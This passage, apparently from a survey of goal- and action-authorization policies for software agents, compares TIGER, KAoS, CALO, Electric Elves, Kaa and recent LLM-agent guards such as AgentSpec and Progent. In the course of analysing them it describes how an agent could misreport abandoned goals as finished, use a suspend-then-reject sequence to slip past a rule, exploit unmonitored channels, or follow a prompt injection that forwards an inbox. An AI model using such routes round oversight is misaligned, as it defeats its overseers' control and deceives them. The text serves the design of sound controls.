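Harland and colleagues give every goal a set of condition-action pairs, which makes it possible to say exactly where a policy would go. When the agent decides to activate goal I, it adds activate(I) to its beliefs. The goal becomes Active if its precondition κ also holds:

⟨κ ∧ activate(I), activate⟩

For rescues, the supervisor's rule adds a third condition:

⟨κ ∧ activate(I) ∧ (severity(I) ≤ 5 ∨ approved(I)), activate⟩

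For surveys, the rule changes the pair that carries out a decision to drop the goal:

⟨drop(I) ∧ (priority(I) ≤ 3 ∨ approved-drop(I)), drop⟩

The pair for aborting a goal needs the same change. Separate pairs drop a goal when it succeeds or fails, and if those are left unchanged, a truck can drop a completed survey goal without asking for approval.

Resuming a suspended goal also needs a condition. Harland and colleagues intend that a goal suspended while still a candidate becomes a candidate again when resumed. But their table of permitted operations appears to let the agent move any suspended goal of accomplishment straight to Active. An agent could then suspend a rescue that nobody had approved and resume it as an active goal, bypassing the check on activation.

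A goal's pairs can't change while the agent runs. If a pair includes the limit of 5, a supervisor can't raise it to 7 mid-operation for goals the agent already has. Storing the limit as a belief would solve this, because the agent can update its beliefs at any time.

The life cycle covers what follows from a decision but leaves open how the agent reaches it. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents* later noted this reliance on an unspecified deliberation function as a limitation. It is convenient for a policy, however, because the added conditions work the same way whether the agent decided by a simple ranking or an elaborate calculation.

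### TIGER: two permission requirements

```
T1  Ask the supervisor before using a plan
      with the feature:  Adopt
      where:             New-Task is a rescue
      when:              the event has severity > 5

T2  Ask the supervisor before using a plan
      with the feature:  Abandon
      where:             Current-Task is a survey
                         with priority > 3
```

The first sentence of the instruction needs no rule, because TIGER's trucks may adopt any goal that no requirement covers. If the supervisor meant that trucks *should* adopt small rescues, the sentence would be a strategy preference.

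T1 misses some rescues, because only events have a severity in Myers and Morley's design. It covers an emergency that the coordinator sends directly to a truck, but not a rescue that arrives from the pool as an ordinary task, which has only a priority. The supervisor needs a third requirement for rescue tasks with a priority above 5, which works as intended only if whoever set the priorities used the scale in the same way.

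T2 covers abandoning a survey but not transferring it back to the coordinator. Whether a transfer counts as dropping the survey depends on what worries the supervisor. A transferred survey still exists, but perhaps no other truck is free to do it.

### KAoS: new actions that the agent has to report

KAoS governs actions, so an administrator first has to define adopting a goal as an action.

```
New action classes
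  AdoptGoal   agent, goal type, severity, approver
  EndGoal     agent, goal type, priority, reason, approver

K1  Forbid   AdoptGoal: rescue, severity 6-10             rank 1
K2  Permit   the same, if approver = supervisor           rank 2
K3  Forbid   EndGoal: survey, priority 4-10,
             reason = agent's own decision                rank 1
K4  Permit   the same, if approver = supervisor           rank 2
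K5  Require  asking the supervisor, whenever K1 blocks
             an attempt to adopt a rescue
```

"Rank" here means a policy's priority, as distinct from the survey's priority. K2 and K4 outrank the bans and lift them when the supervisor has approved. K5 is necessary because neither a ban nor a permission makes an agent ask for approval.

The agent's interpreter would have to report these actions, since no other component detects when the agent commits to a goal. Developers would have to build an enforcer into the interpreter. Just before the interpreter created an intention, the enforcer would send the guard a description of the adoption, including the goal's type and severity, and wait for a reply. Without such an enforcer, the administrator couldn't select AdoptGoal in the policy editor, which lists only actions that KAoS can enforce.

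KAoS can represent details that TIGER's labels leave out. The "reason" property in K3 distinguishes a truck that gives up a survey from one that has finished it. An administrator could add the parent goal as another property and write a policy for subgoals. But these policies depend on the interpreter reporting each property accurately, so a truck that reported every abandoned survey as finished would never trigger K3.

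### CALO: advice about the next set of goals

```
C1  Get permission before adopting a rescue
    of severity > 5
C2  Keep every survey of priority > 3, unless it is
    finished or the user has approved dropping it
C3  Go ahead with rescues of severity 5 or less
    that you propose yourself
```

C1 and C2 are goal advice. By default, CALO only suggests the goals it comes up with, and C3 lifts that restriction. If the user assigns a rescue of severity 8, the assignment presumably counts as approval, so C1 matters mainly for rescues the user didn't assign.

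C2 is surprisingly hard to write. In the model of Thangarajah and colleagues, Gᴬ is the set of adopted goals, Gᶜ the set of candidates, and a prime marks the next state. The obvious formula for a protected survey g is

g ∈ Gᴬ ⇒ g ∈ Gᴬ′

This also forbids suspending the survey, which would return it to Gᶜ. The original instruction left suspension open, so a closer version is

g ∈ Gᴬ ⇒ g ∈ Gᴬ′ ∪ Gᶜ′

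Now the agent can get rid of the survey in two permitted steps. It suspends the survey, which makes it a candidate, and rejects it in the next cycle. The formula doesn't prevent the rejection because the survey is no longer in Gᴬ. Protecting all candidates would stop the agent from declining surveys it had never adopted. The agent therefore has to record which candidates it once adopted. The life cycle does this more neatly by keeping suspended goals separate from pending ones.

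The word "never" also requires the stricter scoring method, which puts advice first. Otherwise a sufficiently valuable rescue could outweigh C2.

### Electric Elves: forbidden actions in a table of states

```
E1  State:   a rescue of severity > 5 is waiting and
             the agent has not yet asked about it
    Forbid:  every action except Ask

E2  State:   a rescue of severity > 5 is waiting and
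             the supervisor has not approved it
    Forbid:  Adopt

E3  State:   the current task is an unfinished survey of
             priority > 3 and the supervisor has not
             approved dropping it
    Forbid:  Drop
```

E1 forbids every action except Ask. If it were written as a required action, as Scerri and colleagues defined the term, the agent would also have to reach the state where the rule applies, so it would be obliged to end up facing a severe emergency.

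E1 requires more than T1 or K5 because the agent must raise every severe rescue with the supervisor. Under T1, a truck in TIGER asks only if it wants to go, and K5 applies only after an agent has tried to go. The phrase "Get approval above that" could mean either that the agent must raise every severe rescue or that it needs approval only for those it wants to take on.

No constraint expresses the first sentence of the instruction. The agent may adopt a small rescue, but whether it does depends on the calculation, and it may ask instead. A supervisor who doesn't want questions about small rescues has to forbid Ask in those states.

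The states also have to include everything the constraints mention. Each of the two approvals can be not requested, requested, given or refused, which makes 16 combinations. Including whether the severity is above 5 and whether the priority is above 3 multiplies this by four, to 64. If the rest of the truck's situation took 1,000 states to describe, the table could grow to 64,000 states, although some combinations would never occur.

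### A request that nobody foresaw

An idle truck receives a request to guard a fuel depot overnight. The supervisor's instruction covers only rescues and surveys, so the system's default modality determines what the truck does.

| System | Default | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| TIGER | Permitted | The truck may adopt it without asking |
| Electric Elves | Permitted, for actions in the model | The agent adopts it if the calculation favours it |
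| KAoS, permissive domain | Permitted | The truck may adopt it without asking |
| KAoS, restrictive domain | Forbidden | The guard blocks it |
| CALO, the user assigns it | Adopt if it fits with the other goals | The agent adopts it |
| CALO, the agent thinks of it | Suggest first | The agent waits for the user |

Even under a permissive default, an agent can adopt only goals that its designers provided for. A truck in TIGER needs a plan for guarding something before it can take on that goal. An agent in Electric Elves can consider only the actions in its model, so it can't take on guarding if the designers left it out. CALO needs an assistance pattern before it can generate the goal. So the systems differ in how they treat goals that the designers foresaw but the supervisor did not.

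In a restrictive KAoS domain, K1 to K5 block far more than the depot. They also block a rescue of severity 2, because nothing permits it. The administrator has to write out the first sentence of the instruction as a policy:

```
K0  Permit   AdoptGoal: rescue, severity 0-5
```

K0 changes nothing in a permissive domain. In a restrictive one, the truck needs K0 as well as permission to adopt surveys, to refuel, and to end a survey it has finished, because ending a goal is now an action. The supervisor's three sentences were complete only if everything else was assumed to be allowed.

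The systems also differ when a fact is missing. Early reports of an emergency may not include its severity. KAoS treats an unknown value as falling within a prohibition, so K1 applies and the truck needs approval. In TIGER, a requirement applies only when the agent's situation matches it, so an emergency of unknown severity would probably not match "severity > 5" and the truck could go. The instruction doesn't cover this case, and a supervisor who moved from one system to the other might not notice the difference until a truck had left without approval or stayed to wait for it.

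### Whether TRAC has authorization policies

The KAoS developers claimed that TRAC, the framework behind TIGER, could not represent authorization policies. But Myers and Morley describe their permission and consultation requirements as "a mechanism to block performance of certain actions", which is what a negative authorization does.

T2 does more than impose an obligation, though the claim is understandable because T2 is worded as an obligation to ask. The truck also can't use the plan until the supervisor agrees. K3 and K4 achieve the same thing in KAoS with a ban and an exception, which are both authorization policies. If the supervisor refused every request under T2, it would work as a flat ban on abandoning important surveys.

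TRAC has no ban that applies without someone's answer. The nearest equivalent is a preference with the modality "should not", which another preference can outweigh.

TRAC has no positive authorizations, and none of its rules lifts another, so it has no counterpart to K2 or K0. A supervisor can often get the same result by rewording the requirements. For example, two requirements would make TIGER as restrictive about new goals as the strict KAoS domain: ask before adopting any task that isn't a rescue, and ask before adopting a rescue of severity above 5. The truck would then have to ask about the fuel depot but could still adopt small rescues alone.

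The KAoS developers were therefore right about permissions, but their claim about prohibitions was wrong or at least too broad. How much the missing permissions matter depends on who writes the rules. In TIGER, a single supervisor wrote them all and could edit a requirement to add an exception, but in a coalition, the officer who needs the exception may not be authorized to change the prohibition.

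## Who enforces a policy and who may change it

The six cases differ in who could change an agent's freedom to act and in what held the agent to the result.

| System | Who starts a change | Grounds | How long it lasts | Who has the last word | Where enforcement sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | The supervisor | The supervisor's view of the operation | Until the supervisor changes it | The supervisor | The agent's interpreter |
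| Electric Elves | The agent, or a user who adds a constraint | Expected utility, or the user's wishes | One decision, or until the user removes the constraint | Often the agent, within the user's constraints | The agent's own table of actions |
| KAoS, coalition | An authorized administrator | A new need, such as sharing submarine reports | Until an administrator changes it | The administrator whose policy takes precedence | Outside the agent |
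| KAoS, space station (planned) | A supervisor | The crew's needs and the robot's abilities | Until the supervisor changes it | The supervisor | Outside the agent |
| Kaa | Kaa | A policy is causing failure and nobody suitable can decide | One occasion or a fixed period | Kaa or a person, as the policy's author chose | Outside the agent |
| CALO | The user | The user's preferences | Until the user changes it | The user, unless a goal outweighs the advice | The agent's choice of goals |

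Only Kaa's changes to written rules could expire automatically. In the other systems, a rule stayed in force until somebody remembered to remove it, even if the reason for it no longer applied.

### The case for a guard outside the agent

A rule that an agent checks itself depends on the agent's code. If a fault in TIGER's interpreter skipped the permission check, nothing else would stop the truck, and the developer of a hostile agent could leave the check out. A guard on the route between the agent and the outside world blocks forbidden actions even if the agent is faulty or hostile, which is why Arabello could control programs whose code its administrators had never read.

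The argument holds only if every forbidden action passes through the guard and the guard has an accurate description of it. A coalition agent with a second, unmonitored network connection could have sent its secrets through it. Since the 1970s, computer security has called a component that meets the first condition a reference monitor, and *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) counts it among the field's settled ideas.

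### The case for checks inside the agent

An agent that checks its own rules can apply them while it is choosing a goal. Suppose trucks need approval to cross a damaged bridge, and a truck leaves its survey for a rescue on the far side. If an outside guard enforces the rule, it stops the truck at the bridge, after the truck has given up the survey and used an hour's fuel, and the truck can't reach the injured people. If the truck had checked the rule while choosing a plan, it would have asked for approval before it left.

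Checks inside the agent also cover omissions, which a guard can miss. For example, when a truck stops surveying, its interpreter has to change or drop a goal, and a rule can apply to that step.

The two arguments are based on different assumptions about the agent. SRI built both TIGER and CALO, so it could put the checks where it wanted. A coalition that accepts other countries' software can't assume that the checks exist or work.

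### Combining the two

The KAoS developers proposed combining the approaches, so that agents would consider policies in their own reasoning while guards continued to enforce them. KAoS already supported much of this, because an agent could query the policies before acting and the guard would check the action again when it happened. At the bridge, a truck could learn that it needed approval by asking KAoS first, but it would have to stop even if it hadn't asked.

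For rules about actions, it works well to have both the agent and a guard check the policy. The agent's check keeps it from wasting effort on actions the guard would block, and the guard limits the damage if that check fails. Both must use the same version of the policy, since an agent with outdated rules will keep planning actions that the guard rejects.

The combination helps much less with rules about goals, because the guard still depends on what the agent reports about its goals. It therefore guarantees that no agent can break the rules about actions, but the rules about goals hold only for agents that report honestly. This is still useful to a team that worries more about software faults than sabotage, provided the faults aren't in the reporting.

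### Whether a program should revise the rules

The argument for an automatic reviser such as Kaa is that a fixed policy can become harmful when conditions change. Kaa needed limits of its own, though, and those can also go out of date. A second program could revise them, but it would need limits too, so the chain of revisers must eventually end with a person or with a rule that stays fixed for the whole operation.

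One way to shorten the chain is to let a program add restrictions freely but require a person's approval to remove them. Wrongly forbidding a mine-clearing robot to move usually just slows the search, while wrongly letting it move without beeping may get someone hurt. Kaa did not work this way, since suspending the duty to beep loosened control. Letting a program add restrictions freely isn't always safe, because a new restriction could keep a robot from getting out of the way of a landing craft.

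### Policies that bind the operator

KAoS policies could restrict people as well as agents, as they did the lieutenant on the pier who wanted another team's robot. A harder case is a policy that prevents the operator of an aircraft from deliberately crashing it. The operator might be malicious or confused, or an intruder who has taken over the controls. The policy is useless if the operator can override it by confirming the command, because the operator is the person it guards against.

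Suppose the engine of an unmanned aircraft fails near a town and the operator wants to bring it down in an empty field. A policy that blocks every deliberate crash rules out this least harmful choice, and the aircraft comes down wherever it runs out of height. To allow an exception, the enforcer would have to detect the emergency from the engine's state and the aircraft's position, or a second person would have to approve the crash. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which classifies ways of delegating authority to AI agents, includes an arrangement of the second kind, in which a delegation is valid only if a set number of people approve it, so no single person can authorize it alone.

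"The human has the last word" can therefore refer to the person at the controls or the people who wrote the policy. One person filled both roles in TIGER, but different people must fill them for the aircraft, and whoever can change the policy has the final say.

### AgentSpec: rules on an agent's next step

Since 2025, researchers have written rule systems for agents in which a large language model chooses each step. These agents act mainly through tool calls, which are requests to run a program, such as an email client, with particular inputs.

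The case for outside enforcement is stronger for agents built on language models, because a language model takes its instructions from text. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, and the model may follow them. The hidden text can override a rule that exists only in the model's instructions. Developers can instead enforce the rule in the ordinary software that passes the model's requests to the tools. That software is outside the model but may still be part of the agent.

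In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), software enforces the rules by intercepting the agent's working loop before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model reconsider.

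Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent:

- **Code:** They gave an agent 750 risky programming instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333. In two of the 25 risk categories, the agent's 58 programs didn't contain the requested fault, so there was nothing to flag. Without those two, the rules caught 333 of 364 programs, or 91%.
- **Household robot:** Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With them it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
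- **Driving:** The rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios.

The researchers wrote the code rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show that AgentSpec can enforce a rule against a known hazard, but are weaker evidence of how it handles hazards nobody has described. They also inspected the 333 flagged programs themselves and let 58 harmless ones run. For a real user, about one in six questions would have been unnecessary.

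OpenAI's o1, a language model, could also write usable rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in a test on unseen cases but prevented violations in only five of the eight driving scenarios.

### Progent: automatic tightening, approval for loosening

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, separated tightening from loosening. Their policies allow or forbid particular tools with particular inputs, and they block any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

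A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval unless the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks this condition, so the check doesn't rely on the language model that proposed the change.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
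2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs to read emails and send Slack messages, which is an expansion and requires approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The policy narrows to messages to that account, without anyone's approval.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver detects an expansion and the approver can refuse.

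On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user.

Tests on AgentDojo provide rare measurements of how fixed and revisable policies compare. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the initial policy stayed fixed. Automatic updates lowered this rate to 1.0% and let the agent complete more tasks. Refusing every expansion of the policy was slightly safer, and having a human review the initial policy and each expansion reduced the rate to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, though a hurried user might review them less carefully than the human in these tests did.

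Progent also lets an organization set fixed policies, and no user or task can allow a call that these policies forbid. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for data, in which the owner sets the maximum access and each agent's policy can only reduce it. A user of such an agent who wants an exception has to ask someone with more authority.

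Strict checks don't have to make an agent less useful. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small fixed checks before tool calls raised the share of tasks an agent completed. The checks blocked mistaken database changes that the agent could not have recovered from.

### Whether the new rules govern goals

AgentSpec and Progent mostly govern actions, as KAoS did. Progent comes a little closer to governing goals because it derives permissions from the user's task. If an attacker gives the agent a new goal, the agent probably lacks the tools for it, though some new goals need only tools the agent already has. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attacker who gets an agent to favour the attacker's product among several valid options.

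AgentSpec can react when an agent ends its task, which might seem to allow a rule against abandoning a survey. An illustrative version would be:

```
rule @keep_survey
trigger agent_finish
check !survey_complete
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

The rule responds by making the model reconsider. Asking the user would not work, because under Wang and colleagues' definition, a user's refusal ends the agent's run. If the user refused to let the agent give up, the agent would stop anyway. The rule also misses an agent that sets the survey aside and never returns to it, because the task never formally ends.

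*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks each tool call against rules written in a logic language. *Sapien* (2026) specifies whole sequences of calls, leaving gaps that the system fills with generated rules as the work proceeds. *Soteria* (2026) checks the agent's complete plan before the agent starts, then blocks any call that would break the rules.

| System | What a rule covers | When the system checks it |
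|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Actions, changes in the surroundings and the end of a task | As each occurs |
| Progent | One tool call and its inputs | Before the call |
| *Sapien* | The sequence of calls so far | Before the next call |
| *Soteria* | A whole plan, then each call | Before the plan starts and before each call |
| Zhu and Wang | Changes to subgoals, then each outward action | Before a subgoal becomes active and before each action |

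The last row comes closest to the control over goals that TIGER and CALO had. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, start from a contract that a person has approved, which sets out permitted sequences of actions, forbidden outcomes and limits on resources. To add a subgoal, replace one or hand one to another agent, the agent has to submit the change with evidence that it stays within the contract. The central test resembles Progent's:

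K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ L_remaining

K_new is the set of action sequences the new subgoal could lead to, K_parent is the set its parent goal allows, and L_remaining is what the contract still permits after the actions so far.

For example, suppose an agent is diagnosing a failed software release. It may select an unreviewed version of the program, and it may direct public traffic to the selected version, but it may not do both until that version has been reviewed. A list of permitted actions can't express this rule, because each action is acceptable alone. If the agent replaces its subgoal with the easier one of getting the public site to respond, and leaves out the review, Zhu and Wang's checker rejects the new subgoal before the agent redirects any traffic.

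The evaluation used 48 cases in which the agent's work drifted outside the contract and 48 harmless counterparts. With a simple list of permitted actions, the agent reached a forbidden outcome in 33 of the drifted cases. With the full mechanism, it reached none and completed all the harmless tasks. A simpler check on past and planned actions also prevented every forbidden outcome, so most of that improvement came from considering sequences of actions. However, it let through 11 drifted cases, which exceeded resource limits, relied on outdated approvals or lacked evidence for combining subtasks.

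Zhu and Wang constructed these cases themselves, in a small world where the checker knew every possible action and its effects. They leave it to others to turn a request in ordinary language into a contract, which is the step where guards are weakest. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* points out that credential-based frameworks can't judge whether an action matches what the user meant. *Sapien* lets a language model judge some conditions written in ordinary language, but that model could also make mistakes.

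Within those limits, Zhu and Wang's design implements the combination that the KAoS developers wanted, and it partly fixes the weakness over goals. An agent can keep a subgoal secret, but doing so gains it no permissions, because every outward action still has to fit an approved goal. Preventing an agent from abandoning a goal is harder. If the contract requires a finished survey, the agent can't mark the task complete without one, but nothing makes it keep surveying.

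### Approvals that go out of date

A person's approval can remain in effect after the facts that justified it have changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 security advisories from three products in use. In 12, the agent's action went beyond what the person had approved. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a change to, for example, the script it covered or the policy behind it.

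The proposed remedy is to check authority again when an action takes effect. In tests with LangChain, a common framework for building agents, this check blocked 28 changes to data that the unmodified software made without authority. The model could not have caught these itself, because it had no turn between the change in authority and the action. When a relevant policy changes, Zhu and Wang's system goes further and suspends the work until the checker authorizes it again under the new policy.

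*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, considers when to revise a delegation. The triggers include a change in the task, a more urgent task, an exhausted budget, a failed check and an agent that stops responding. Under the proposal, if a failure is reversible, the system may automatically hand the work to another agent. If it is irreversible and the stakes are high, the system must stop the work or refer it to a person.

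Under the proposal, a delegator may separately grant or withhold the authority to pursue subgoals, and that authority could change over time. In high-stakes work, an agent would receive permissions only for the duration of the task, sometimes after a person approved them. If the agent behaved suspiciously, the system would immediately revoke its permissions and any it had passed on to other agents. Further rules would limit which permissions an agent may pass on, much as KAoS used policies about policies.

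Immediate revocation makes sense for an agent under an attacker's control, but it can leave ordinary work in a bad state. A truck that loses every permission halfway through a delivery can't drop its supplies at a depot. A safer rule would let an agent that is only slow or over budget keep the permissions it needs to clean up. Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework but report no experiments, so it is unknown how often automatic revocation would help or do harm.

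*Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, September 2026) sets two conditions for legitimate delegation. Users must be able to suspend, modify or revoke an agent's authority, and that authority can't come from default settings or a general acceptance of terms. By this standard, a CALO user who lets the assistant start any task from their manager has delegated legitimately if they chose the rule and can withdraw it, but not if the rule was a default setting.

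Mateescu also asks whether people will still be able to use these powers. Someone who rarely takes part in the work may lose the understanding needed to supervise it. Progent's low rate of approvals could then be a drawback as well as a benefit, because a user who sees few requests gets little practice in judging them. The evidence is indirect. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people that linked frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking, but the survey did not cover delegation to agents.
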